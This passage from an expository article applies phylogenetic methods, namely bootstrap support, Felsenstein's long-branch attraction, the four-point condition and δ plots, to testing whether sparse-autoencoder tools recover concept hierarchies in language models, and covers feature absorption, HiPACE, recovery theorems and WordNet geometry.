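4. For each clade, report the share of trees that contain it. This share is the clade's support.

Suppose we have 20 characters for two dogs and two cats. Three group the dogs together, one groups the poodle with the Siamese, and 16 don't favor any grouping. A method that chooses the grouping with the most support will pair the dogs. That pairing has the most support in 78% of the bootstrap samples, the poodle and the Siamese have the most in 9%, and the rest are ties. The support for pairing the dogs is modest because only four characters favor any grouping, and one of them conflicts with the other three.

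Support of 95% doesn't necessarily mean that a clade has a 95% chance of being real. *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees* defends Felsenstein's method against the claim that it is biased, but offers a correction that brings the support values closer to ordinary confidence levels. The correction requires considerably more computation.

The bootstrap assumes that the characters are independent. The numbers in an activation are the obvious counterpart of characters, but they are not independent, since a single feature usually affects many of them at once. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent either. If 150 of the poodle latent's 200 firings come from one article about a dog show, resampling single tokens will make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Resampling whole prompts or documents is safer.

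Prompts are only one source of variation. An experimenter can also retrain the SAE or the network:

| What varies | What low support would suggest |
|---|---|
| Prompts or documents | The branch depends on a few texts. |
| SAE's random starting point | The tool finds the branch only in some runs. |
| Network's random starting point | Networks trained on the same data may not all learn the branch. |

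Resampling prompts takes little compute because it needs no new training. Retraining the SAE takes more and makes clades harder to count, since latent 512 in one run is unrelated to latent 512 in the next. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features are shared between SAEs trained from different starting points. With a planted tree, the experimenter can first match each run's latents to the planted concepts and then count clades of concepts. Retraining the network takes the most compute, and three runs can give only four support values: 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

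A wrong clade can also get high support, because resampling shows only how much the answer varies, and a method that makes the same mistake every time gives the same answer every time. In the earlier example of dogs and cats on long branches, the distance from poodle to Siamese was 3 and from poodle to beagle 5. If resampling the prompts changes these distances by only a few tenths, agglomerative clustering will pair the poodle with the Siamese in practically every sample. The false clade will get support of nearly 100%, and adding prompts would only bring it closer to 100%. A false clade can also get high support if all the prompts about poodles and Siamese cats share a phrase that the other prompts lack, because those prompts will still share it in every resample.

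In an ordinary model, nobody could tell a false clade with high support from a true one. With planted trees, experimenters can measure how often such false clades occur. They run a tool on many planted trees, collect all the clades with support above 95%, and count how many are real. If only 70% are, a clade that the tool reports with that much support has about a 70% chance of being real, at least on data similar to the planted data.

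## When more data lead to the right tree and when they do not

A false clade can have almost full bootstrap support, and more data of the same kind can raise it further. To find out whether a method's mistakes would disappear with more data, one has to assume how the data arose and work out what the method would return from unlimited data. Biologists have studied their methods this way since the 1970s. The corresponding results for SAEs are recent and cover only a few simple cases.

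### Consistency, accuracy and identifiability

A method is consistent if it is nearly certain to return the true tree once it has enough data. The same method can be consistent for data generated in one way but not in another. The clustering procedure that Sobotka and colleagues used might be consistent for balanced planted trees, but it would never return a comb-shaped tree, however much data it had.

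A consistent method may still be inaccurate on a data set of realistic size. For example, a method that discards 999 of every 1,000 characters could be consistent, but given 2,000 characters it would use only two and could fail. An inconsistent method can also be accurate on a small data set if its built-in biases happen to suit the tree.

Identifiability depends on the trees and the data, not on the method. A tree is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to distinguish it from every other tree. In the two-state flip model used earlier, the root's position is not identifiable. No method can therefore be consistent for rooted trees on such data, although several are consistent for unrooted trees.

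Identifiability can also fail when some characters change faster than others. Suppose all characters evolve on the same tree, but some have one set of branch lengths and the rest have another. For certain combinations of lengths, the mixture produces exactly the same pattern frequencies as a different tree with a single set of lengths. The lengths have to satisfy two equations, so an exact match would be rare, but a near match could still make the two trees very hard to tell apart.

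### A method that more data mislead

Parsimony builds an evolutionary tree by picking the one that explains the characters with the fewest changes. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, proved that it can converge on the wrong tree as the number of characters grows. In his example with four leaves, the true tree pairs A with B and C with D. A character flips with probability p on the long branches to A and C, and with probability q on the short branches to B and D and the short internal branch between the two pairs.

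Only characters that divide the leaves two against two affect parsimony's choice. If A and B have one state and C and D the other, the character needs one change on the true tree and two on any other tree. Parsimony therefore returns the pairing that has the most characters in its favour. For p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Pattern | Probability per character |
|---|---|
| A matches B, C matches D (true pairing) | 0.068 |
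| A matches C, B matches D | 0.124 |
| A matches D, B matches C | 0.052 |

The misleading pattern mostly comes from separate flips on the two long branches and no flip elsewhere, which has probability 0.4² × 0.9³ ≈ 0.117. A single flip on the internal branch, which would reveal the true pairing, has probability 0.1 × 0.6² × 0.9² ≈ 0.029. Other combinations of flips make up the rest of each pattern's probability.

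With 10 characters, the true pattern outnumbers the misleading one in about 21% of data sets. With 100 characters the share is about 8%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.002%. The more data parsimony has, the more certain it is to pair A with C. In general, it converges on the wrong tree when

p² > q(1 − q)

which here is 0.16 > 0.09. Agglomerative clustering made the opposite mistake in the earlier example of dogs and cats, where it joined the two leaves on short branches.

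The failure requires very unequal branches, but the probabilities can be small. For small q, parsimony fails roughly when p exceeds the square root of q. If all the flips became ten times rarer, with p = 0.04 and q = 0.01, parsimony would be consistent, because two separate flips would then be much rarer than one flip on the internal branch.

Felsenstein acknowledged that real characters are rarely independent and rarely all follow the same probabilities. He didn't think this justified using parsimony, because nobody had shown that parsimony does better under more realistic assumptions. He wrote that biologists should consider their methods "guilty until proven innocent".

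### Maps of success

On a plot with q on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 0.5, parsimony fails in the corner above a quarter-circle boundary. This corner takes up about 21% of the plot. When q is 0.01, parsimony fails once p exceeds 0.10. When q is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and when q is 0.2, it is 0.4.

In 1993, John Huelsenbeck and David Hillis drew such maps for 16 tree-building methods under three models of DNA evolution. They calculated where each method would converge on the true four-leaf tree with unlimited data, and simulated how it performed with limited data. All three versions of parsimony they examined failed in part of the map. Neighbour joining converged on the true tree across the whole map only when its distance formula matched the way the sequences had evolved. Average linkage failed over a large area whichever formula it used.

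The maps also show that a consistent method can be inaccurate when data are limited. James Lake's method was consistent everywhere when its assumptions held, but it performed poorly over most of the map with up to 500 variable characters. Even a concept-tree tool with a proof of consistency would therefore need tests on data sets of the size researchers use.

### When distances lead to the right tree

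The four-point condition is the central result for methods that work from distances. Any four leaves can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split has a sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal, and the smallest belongs to the true pairing. A table of distances that meets this condition for every set of four leaves fits exactly one unrooted tree.

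The distances in the earlier example of dogs and cats meet it:

- poodle–beagle plus Siamese–Persian: 5 + 5 = 10
- poodle–Siamese plus beagle–Persian: 3 + 9 = 12
- poodle–Persian plus beagle–Siamese: 6 + 6 = 12

The smallest sum pairs the two dogs with each other and the two cats with each other. The gap of 2 is twice the length of the internal branch, so the branch has length 1.

Measured distances always contain some error. In 1999, Kevin Atteson proved that neighbour joining returns the correct tree, whatever the number of leaves, if the error in every distance is less than half the length of the shortest internal branch. In this example the limit is 0.5. Errors just below 0.5 could raise the smallest sum to almost 11 and lower the other two to just above 11, but it would still be the smallest. With errors of 0.6, the first sum could rise to 11.2 and the second could fall to 10.8, and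 neighbour joining would pair the poodle with the Siamese.

This guarantee makes neighbour joining consistent whenever more data shrink all the errors towards zero. That happens only if the distances add up along the branches. The obvious measure, the share P of characters on which two leaves differ, often doesn't. In Felsenstein's example with unlimited data, it gives a sum of 0.84 for the true pairing but a lower sum, 0.73, for A with C and B with D, so neighbour joining would make the same mistake as parsimony. With the logarithmic distance from the flip model, −ln(1 − 2P), the sums become 3.67 for the true pairing and 4.11 for both others, so neighbour joining succeeds.

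The choice of distance can determine whether a method for clustering activations is consistent. If the two states are coded as −1 and +1, the cosine between two leaves is 1 − 2P, where P is the share of characters that differ. The usual cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, is therefore 2P, twice the measure that fails. The negative logarithm of the cosine would work under the flip model. Real activations need not follow that model, so the logarithm may not be right for them either.

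Atteson's result also applies when a network's own distances don't quite fit a tree. In the idealised linear network discussed earlier, the cosine distances after training on Sobotka and colleagues' taxonomy fit the planted tree, and the shortest internal branch, between the animals and the plants, has a length of 0.23. Each distance in a real network could therefore differ from these by up to 0.115, and neighbour joining would still recover the planted tree. Averaging activations over more prompts brings the measured distances closer to the network's own distances. If those are too far from a tree's, the guarantee doesn't hold however many prompts are used.

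### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood selects the tree and branch lengths that make the data most probable. It is consistent if the model of change is correct and the tree is identifiable. With enough data, the pattern frequencies approach their true values, and only the true tree can match all of them. In Felsenstein's example, the misleading pattern is the most common of the three, but a tree that pairs A with C could not also match the frequencies of all the other patterns.

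Likelihood loses this advantage if it has to estimate too many unknowns. One version estimates both the tree and the state of every character in every extinct ancestor. Each new character then adds new unknowns, so the amount of data per unknown never grows. This version always returns the same tree as parsimony, so it is inconsistent under the same conditions.

The model of change will also be wrong to some extent. In *The Robustness of Two Phylogenetic Methods*, Huelsenbeck (1995) compared maximum likelihood with neighbour joining on data simulated on three four-leaf trees. The data violated the methods' assumptions to varying degrees. Maximum likelihood did better in 29 of 36 cases, an advantage he described as slight.

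An SAE resembles the inconsistent version of likelihood in that it must estimate which latents are active, and how strongly, for every new input. This resemblance does not prove that the SAE will fail, but its training loss gives a more direct reason to expect problems.

### Why more activations do not cure absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated the problem using only four features. The features' directions were at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space, and each feature had strength 1 whenever it fired. One fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million artificial activations.

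When the four features fired independently, the SAE recovered them all perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, without changing how often it fired. This made it a child of the common feature, as "poodle" is a child of "dog". In this analogy, the dog latent now fired on dogs except poodles, and the direction of the poodle latent became the sum of the "dog" and "poodle" directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

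The SAE had enough latents and ample data. It preferred the wrong solution because the sparsity penalty, which here is the sum of the latents' strengths, made that solution cheaper:

| Input | Share of inputs | Penalty for the true features | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog that is not a poodle | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Poodle | 5% | 2 (both latents fire) | 1 (only the poodle latent fires) |
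| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, so training selects the one with the lower average penalty, which is absorption. More samples only make the estimate of that average more precise. A coverage search on the result would find no link between dog and poodle, because the dog latent never fires on poodles. The plain SAE combined with a coverage search is therefore inconsistent on these data, much as parsimony is in Felsenstein's example.

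Chanin and colleagues also proved that nothing stops training from drifting towards absorption. Let δ measure how far it has gone, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The poodle latent's direction is then "poodle" plus δ times "dog", and the dog latent fires on poodles with strength 1 − δ. The reconstruction stays perfect at every δ, while the average penalty for these two latents is

(share of inputs with both features) × (2 − δ) + (share with only the parent)

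This falls steadily as δ rises, so even a small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof allows the poodle latent's direction to be longer than 1. Many SAEs fix the length at 1. The poodle latent then needs a strength of about 1.41 to reproduce both features, and the average penalty is 0.27, still less than 0.30.

The result is less extreme if the strengths vary. When the parent's strength had a variance of 0.1, its latent still fired weakly on some inputs with the child. The latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, but did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another variant, the child fired without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. A coverage search would still find the link in this variant, unless it set a threshold for the parent's strength.

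The same pattern occurs in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting the latent had no significant effect. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

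### When one latent replaces a whole family

A sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite failure, in which a general latent replaces the latents for its special cases. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a formula in *HiPACE* for when this gives a lower loss. They also call this absorption, although here the children's latents disappear, rather than the parent's latent failing to activate. A concept tree would then be missing leaves.

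In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a times a direction of its own, and all these directions are at right angles. Suppose k children of the same parent are active at once, and each active latent costs a fixed penalty λ. There are two simple ways to represent the input:

- One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs kλ.
- A single latent for the parent costs λ but loses what is specific to each child, which adds an error of ka².

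The single latent is cheaper when the penalty exceeds

λ = a²k / (k − 1)

For a = 0.5 and k = 3, this boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. With a penalty of 0.3, the loss is 0.90 for separate latents and 1.05 for the single latent, so the children keep their own latents. With a penalty of 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the parent's latent replaces the children's. The boundary falls to 0.28 for ten active children and approaches 0.25 as the number grows. With one active child there is no boundary, because the child's own latent incurs no more penalty than the parent's and leaves no error.

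The formula also suggests a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. If the innermost SAE forces one latent to represent the parent, each child's latent represents only what is specific to that child. The SAE would keep such a latent only if the penalty is below a², or 0.25 in this example. At a penalty of 0.3, a plain SAE would keep the three children but a Matryoshka SAE would drop them. This assumes that the innermost latent matches the parent, which the design does not guarantee.

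To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues compared the efficiency of the two representations on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and a. The point at which using the parent's latent became more efficient was always within about 5% of the prediction. This check confirms the arithmetic when the number of active children varies, but it involved no training. In a separate experiment with trained TopK SAEs, the prediction was roughly right in 12 of 16 combinations. The four failures were all in families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent as well as latents for what was specific to the children.

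They then tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M on families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each family, they measured whether the SAE's directions matched the parent better than the children. The theory predicts that the parent's advantage is smaller in families with a higher boundary. They developed the measure on 50 families and then applied it unchanged to new ones. The correlation was −0.605 in 75 new families at layer 6 and −0.914 in 41 at layer 11. When they replaced the children with words from other families, none of 500 shuffles gave a result as strong.

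This is good evidence that the SAEs' directions reflect real families, but weaker evidence for the boundary. The formula needs the number of children active at once, which nobody knows for real text, so the researchers used the size of the family. They also corrected the correlation for family size, which leaves the distinctiveness of the children, a, as the main source of variation. Children that differ more from one another might have better-matched directions for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The researchers also did not vary the sparsity of the SAEs, so they could not test whether families collapse at the predicted point.

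Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test also failed. It measured how often the same latent was the most active one for all the children of a family. Passing required this measure to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the boundary, but the correlation was +0.41. They attribute much of this to a flaw in the measure, its dependence on family size, and they developed the successful measure only afterwards.

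In another experiment, they added a family's parent direction to the model's activations, which made the parent category slightly more likely in the output. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect (0.0523), while random directions had almost none. These directions therefore affect the model's output, but the experiment does not show which of them belongs at the top of the family.

### When a larger SAE recovers parents and children

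Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They proved what they call the hierarchical recovery principle, which gives conditions under which a large enough SAE has separate latents for a parent and its children. It covers many small families, each with one parent and two children, and assumes the following:

- Every input contains the same number of families, and each family contributes its parent and exactly one child.
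- Each child appears often enough within its family, and no family always accompanies another.
- The strengths of the active features vary widely, and no combination of them is very rare.
- The directions of the features are distinct enough that a small set of them never nearly cancels out. The same holds for the SAE's latents.
- The SAE may use exactly as many latents per input as there are active features, and its training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible loss.

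For an SAE with m latents, sort the families by frequency and set aside the m/3 most common, since each needs three latents. Let T be the sum of the frequencies of all the others. For any F1 below 1 that one chooses, there is a constant C such that the SAE reaches it for the parent and both children of every family whose frequency is at least

C × T

T shrinks as the SAE grows. Once the SAE has three latents per family, T is zero and the SAE recovers all the families.

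The guarantee covers when the latents fire but not their directions, which the data don't determine. For example, an activation made of "dog" at strength 1 and "poodle" at strength 0.5 is identical to one made of a "dog" latent at 1.5 and a "poodle" latent at 0.5 whose direction is "poodle" minus "dog". The same latents fire on the same inputs either way. Clustering the directions of an SAE that learned the second version could therefore produce the wrong tree, even if every latent fired exactly when it should.

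The proof does not give a useful value for C, and the guarantee grows slowly with the SAE's size. In the corresponding theorem for features without a hierarchy, if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the SAE's size. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recover many more features than the theorem guarantees.

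They also simulated 1,024 families and trained SAEs of different sizes on them. At the correct sparsity, between 92% and 99% of the latents, depending on the SAE's size, had a counterpart with similar firings in every larger SAE. The share that had a counterpart with a similar direction was 62% in the smallest SAE and rose to 92% in one with 2,048 latents. These results agree with the theory, but they measure how well the SAEs match each other, not how well they match the planted features.

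### Why the two theories do not conflict

HiPACE and the recovery theorem differ on whether an SAE keeps a family's members apart because they describe different situations. The boundary in HiPACE exists only when at least two siblings are active at once, while the recovery theorem assumes that exactly one is. HiPACE also penalizes every active latent. The recovery theorem allows the SAE a fixed number of active latents, enough for all the active features, so leaving a latent silent has no benefit.

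That budget also helps explain why the theorem is consistent with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. Their features always had the same strength, so one latent could carry the right amount of both "dog" and "poodle". If the strengths vary, an input with 0.9 of "dog" and 0.2 of "poodle" and another with 0.3 and 0.8 need different mixtures, and no single direction fits both. Absorption then reduces accuracy, and with the right budget it has no benefit that makes up for the loss. SynthSAEBench falls between the two cases, because its rule that a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's keeps the mixture steadier, which should make absorption more likely.

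Peng and colleagues offer a simple account that includes both kinds of failure. They consider "pet" with the children "dog" and "cat", and ask what an SAE would learn with different numbers of latents for the family:

| Latents for the family | What they represent | What a concept tree would lack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat" | Both children |
| 2 | "pet" plus "dog", and "pet" plus "cat" | The parent |
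| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | Nothing |

On this account, a parent that a small SAE represents should disappear in a medium-sized one and return in a large one. This pattern appeared in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as a single list of numbers. With 512 latents, the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of test words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 latents, these shares fell to 24% and 34%, and separate latents covered "ab" and "ap". With 131,072 latents, the shares rose to 95% and 93%.

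The larger SAE could also activate more latents per input, 128 instead of 32. When the researchers raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared, so the lower limit was probably the main cause.

Researchers still disagree about whether changing the size and sparsity of SAEs can solve absorption. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and concluded that such changes would not be enough. Peng and colleagues expect parents to return if researchers keep enlarging SAEs and set the sparsity correctly. The evidence comes from different models, and nobody knows the correct sparsity for either. Training SAEs of increasing size on one planted forest, with several limits on active latents, would test both claims directly.

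### More samples, more latents and more concepts

"More data" can mean three different things, and a tool may improve with one but not another.

More samples bring an SAE's loss on the training data closer to its true average. This helps if the planted features have the lowest loss. In the four-feature experiment, absorption had the lowest loss, so a billion samples would have led to the same result as 100 million.

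More latents help if the SAE was too small to represent whole families, but not if the penalty favours the wrong solution. The SAE in the four-feature experiment already had a latent for every feature, and adding more would not have reduced the penalty for the dog latent firing on poodles.

More concepts usually make the task harder, but for the recovery theorem, the total frequency of the concepts that don't fit into the SAE matters more than their number. A thousand additional families that each appear on 0.001% of inputs add only 0.01 to T. A hundred thousand such families add 1, so inputs contain one of them on average. The guarantee then covers no families, because C is greater than 1 and no family can appear on more than 100% of inputs.

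Distance methods face a similar difficulty with larger trees, because distances along longer paths are harder to estimate. Satisfying Atteson's condition comfortably requires the standard error of the largest distances to be at most a third of the permitted error. For a balanced tree in the flip model with a flip probability of 0.1 on every branch, this takes about 10,000 characters with eight leaves and about 150,000 with 64. Neighbour joining often succeeds with far fewer characters, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even so, a tool that works on eight invented entities may need much more data for a realistic hierarchy.

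### From recovered features to a recovered tree

Once an SAE has a latent for every planted feature, a coverage search still has to link them, and a high F1 for each latent may not be enough to find every link. For example, a parent's latent with an F1 of 0.99 and no false firings misses about 2% of the parent's firings. If all of these misses fall on a child that accounts for half of the parent's firings, coverage is still 0.96. If they fall on a child that accounts for only 5%, coverage drops to 0.60, and a search with a threshold of 0.9 misses the link.

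The assumptions of Peng and colleagues are strong enough to close this gap for their small families. The theorem allows any F1 below 1, so a large enough SAE can bring the coverage of every true link arbitrarily close to 1. The coverage of false links stays below a fixed limit. Suppose each child appears in at least 40% of its family's inputs, and any other given family is absent from at least half of them. The child then appears without that other family on at least 20% of its own family's inputs, so the other family's parent covers at most 80% of the child's firings. A threshold of 0.9 separates the true links from the false ones, and a coverage search would return the planted families.

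This amounts to a consistency result for a concept-tree tool, but only for trees with one parent and two children. Peng and colleagues note that the theorem could extend to more children. They prove nothing for deeper trees, in which a middle-level concept such as "dog" is both a child and a parent.

On real embeddings, they searched their largest SAE for links with a rule stricter than plain coverage. The parent had to cover at least 70% of the child's firings, even after an allowance for chance, and the child could cover at most half of the parent's. The parent also had to fire at least five times as often on the child's texts as on texts in general. After they deleted shortcuts, 114,762 links remained among the 131,072 latents, and some latents still had several parents. The part of this graph they label "Food" includes cheeses and sausages, but also a latent for the fine print about recommended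 daily values on food labels.

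## What success on a planted tree says about an ordinary model

Nobody knows how many of the 114,762 links that Peng and colleagues found in real embeddings are correct. If the same search did well on planted trees, we would have more reason to trust the links. How much more depends on how closely the planted data resemble the real data, and on whether the concepts in an ordinary model form a tree.

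### What a failure shows

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails on it has "little hope" on a real language model, because the benchmark's activations are sums of fixed feature directions, which is the case SAEs are designed for. SAEs still make mistakes on the benchmark, and these mistakes can't be explained by features not being directions, which is a common excuse when an SAE does badly on a language model.

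The argument works if the planted data are at least as easy as real data in every respect that matters to the tool. This is plausible for linearity but not for every other property. A tool that clusters directions would fail completely on SynthSAEBench, where directions do not reflect the trees, but it might do well on a real model where the directions for poodles and beagles are similar.

The SAE of Muchane and colleagues is a less extreme case. The benchmark's trees match its assumption that siblings are never active together, but not its assumptions that there are only two levels and that an active parent always has an active child. If the SAE failed on the benchmark, an experimenter could test whether this mismatch caused the failure by planting trees that meet all three assumptions.

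The settings can also make planted data too hard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, strength of correlation or amount of hierarchy for a language model. A failure is therefore strong evidence against a tool only if the data meet the tool's assumptions and the tool fails across the plausible range of settings.

### When the generator suits the tool

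Success is harder to generalize to a real model, because a tool can succeed by relying on an assumption built into the generator. Activation coverage, for example, relies on a child feature never firing without its parent. In a real model, the poodle feature might fire without the dog feature on 15% of its tokens, such as in texts about poodle skirts. Coverage would then be at most 0.85, and a search with a threshold of 0.9 would miss the link. If every link were like this, a search that recovered all the planted trees would find nothing in the real model, even though the model's hierarchy is still strong.

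Tree-building methods in biology are just as sensitive to a wrong model, as the maps by Huelsenbeck and Hillis showed. With unlimited data and the logarithmic distance, neighbour joining finds the true tree in Felsenstein's four-leaf example. Now suppose that half of the characters can never change, perhaps because any change would kill the organism, and that the biologist uses the same formula without knowing this. The sums of distances become:

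| Pairing | All characters can change | Half cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D (true) | 3.67 | 1.09 |
| A with C, B with D | 4.11 | 0.94 |
| A with D, B with C | 4.11 | 1.15 |

Neighbour joining chooses the smallest sum, so it now converges on the wrong tree. In simulations where every character could change, it would have recovered the right tree every time. Even a generator fitted to real data can mislead. Sousa and colleagues found that simulations based on their viruses poorly predicted which method would recover the real tree.

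One safeguard is to test a tool on generators with different assumptions. Brill and Carlson's percolation data are useful because theory fixes most of the data's properties, leaving the experimenter few settings to adjust in the tool's favour.

Another safeguard is to break an assumption gradually. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) does this in a study of similarity between models' representations. It places a hierarchy of 84 concepts in 512-dimensional spaces, with each child's own component at right angles to its parent's vector, and then changes the angle step by step. The measured similarity falls as the right angles disappear. For a coverage search, an experimenter could raise the share of child firings that occur without the parent from 0% to 30% and see when the search stops recovering the tree.

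### Whether ordinary concepts form a tree

A planted tree gives each concept one parent, but real concepts can have several. A dog, for example, is both a mammal and a pet. WordNet also allows several parents, so Nava and Wyart (2026) had to reduce its noun graph to a tree before they could test their theory in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They chose the parents that made the hierarchy deepest and dropped ambiguous words. Anyone who uses WordNet as a reference tree has to make similar choices, and the resulting tree depends on them.

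A structure that allows a concept to have several parents may fit better than a tree. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers that one concept is a case of another if it scores highly on the other's attributes. The resulting pairs matched WordNet's with an F1 of up to 0.77 for animals and 0.76 for food.

Groupings also depend on purpose. A zoologist groups dogs with wolves, while a pet shop groups them with cats. Language models' activations can reflect such changes of context. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts to impose a scrambled order on familiar sequences such as the days of the week. In one check, the imposed order tied with 14 others for the best fit to the activations, out of 5,040 possible orders of seven items. This experiment tested orders rather than trees, but a recovered tree may also be specific to the prompts used to recover it.

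Some concepts may not have a single direction. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that some are inherently multi-dimensional. Months are a likely example, since they follow the seasons in a circle. Any tree of the months has to separate two neighbours on that circle, such as December and January.

### Measuring how tree-like the data are

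Clustering returns a tree whether or not the data fit one, so biologists often check the fit first. Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, introduced a check based on the three sums in the four-point condition. As *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* defines it, the score for four leaves is

δ = (largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

δ is at most 1, and it is 0 if the two largest sums are equal, as in a perfect tree. If all three sums are equal, δ is defined as 0.

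Take these invented distances between four animals:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Wolf | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Cat | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Lion | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The three sums are:

- dog–wolf plus cat–lion: 4 + 4 = 8
- dog–cat plus wolf–lion: 5 + 5 = 10
- dog–lion plus wolf–cat: 8 + 8 = 16

So δ = (16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 0.75, which is far from tree-like. The distances combine two groupings, with canines and felines 4 units apart and pets and wild animals 3 units apart. Each animal also adds 0.5 to its distance from every other animal. Neighbour joining would pair the dog with the wolf and the cat with the lion, and its tree would not show that the grouping into pets and wild animals is almost as strong.

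A split network shows both groupings. For these distances, it has a 4-by-3 rectangle in the middle with one animal attached at each corner. *SplitsTree* (Huson, 1998) presented a program that draws such networks. Data without conflicts produce an ordinary tree, and the more boxes there are, the less tree-like the data.

Months give the most extreme result. If January, April, July and October are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring months are 3 apart and opposite months are 6 apart. The sums are 6, 6 and 12, so δ is 1.

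The average δ over all sets of four leaves describes the whole table of distances, and a histogram of the values is called a δ plot. *Computational analysis reveals historical trajectory of East Polynesian lunar calendars* computed δ scores and drew a split network for 48 lists of names for the nights of the moon before building a tree. Individual lists had scores such as 0.21 and 0.31, whereas independent random distances with a symmetric distribution would average 0.5. According to the study of dialects, there is no known statistical test for comparing two δ scores.

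The δ score can be high even when a concept tree is correct. The four children of a parent in SynthSAEBench should all be equally far apart, which makes the three sums equal and δ zero. But even the slightest noise makes the sums differ at random, and the average δ for such sets rises to about 0.5. A related measure, the Q-residual, stays small here because it depends on the size of the gap between the two largest sums. *A phylogenetic classification of the Je language family* uses both measures, and a study of concept trees should too.

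Neither measure applies directly to coverage graphs. The obvious substitute is to count the latents with more than one parent. Errors in the SAE can produce extra parents even when the concepts form a true tree, so this count is informative only when compared with the count from planted trees.

### The geometry of WordNet concepts

The most detailed evidence about natural hierarchies concerns how the directions for their concepts relate. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reasoned that adding the "animal" direction to a model's last activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. They proved that, under their definitions, a child concept's vector must then equal its parent's vector plus a component perpendicular to the parent's.

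They tested this on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3. Each token has one unembedding vector, which the model compares with its last activation to compute how likely that token is to come next. They first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each of 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, all with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

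The vectors generalised to new words. Park and colleagues estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words and measured how far the unembedding vectors of the other 30% extended along it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words in the concept and 0 for other words, and the averages were close to these values. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members scored near 0.

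The right angles between a parent and what a child adds to it also appeared, but they are weak evidence on their own. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and for unembeddings with random, untrained values. A made-up hierarchy adapted from that paper shows why. Suppose that a, b and c are word vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, that all three words are "bleggs", and that only the first is a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then

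blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The result is zero for any set of such words and any subset of that set, whatever the words mean. Whitening brings real word vectors closer to this case by pushing the angles between them towards 90 degrees.

In a reply to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child − parent) was far from zero. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this control is too easy to pass. If a random parent r is at right angles to the child, then r · (child − r) = −‖r‖², which cannot be zero.

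The stricter control estimates every concept from its own random 70% of words, so the child's sample is no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. If the word vectors were at exact right angles to one another, a parent with 100 words and a child with 50 would give about −0.24, so the shuffled result is roughly what meaningless categories should produce. The real vectors probably stay near zero because words in the same class resemble one another, so a sample represents the rest of the class.

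Random and shuffled concepts therefore show the geometry in the simple test but not in the strict one. This is good evidence that WordNet's classes correspond to real groups in the model's vocabulary. However, WordNet supplied every parent and child, so the result doesn't show whether a tool could discover the hierarchy on its own.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart traced this geometry to a simple cause, which is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. After correcting for how common each word is, they found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between two words in the tree:

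co-occurrence ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

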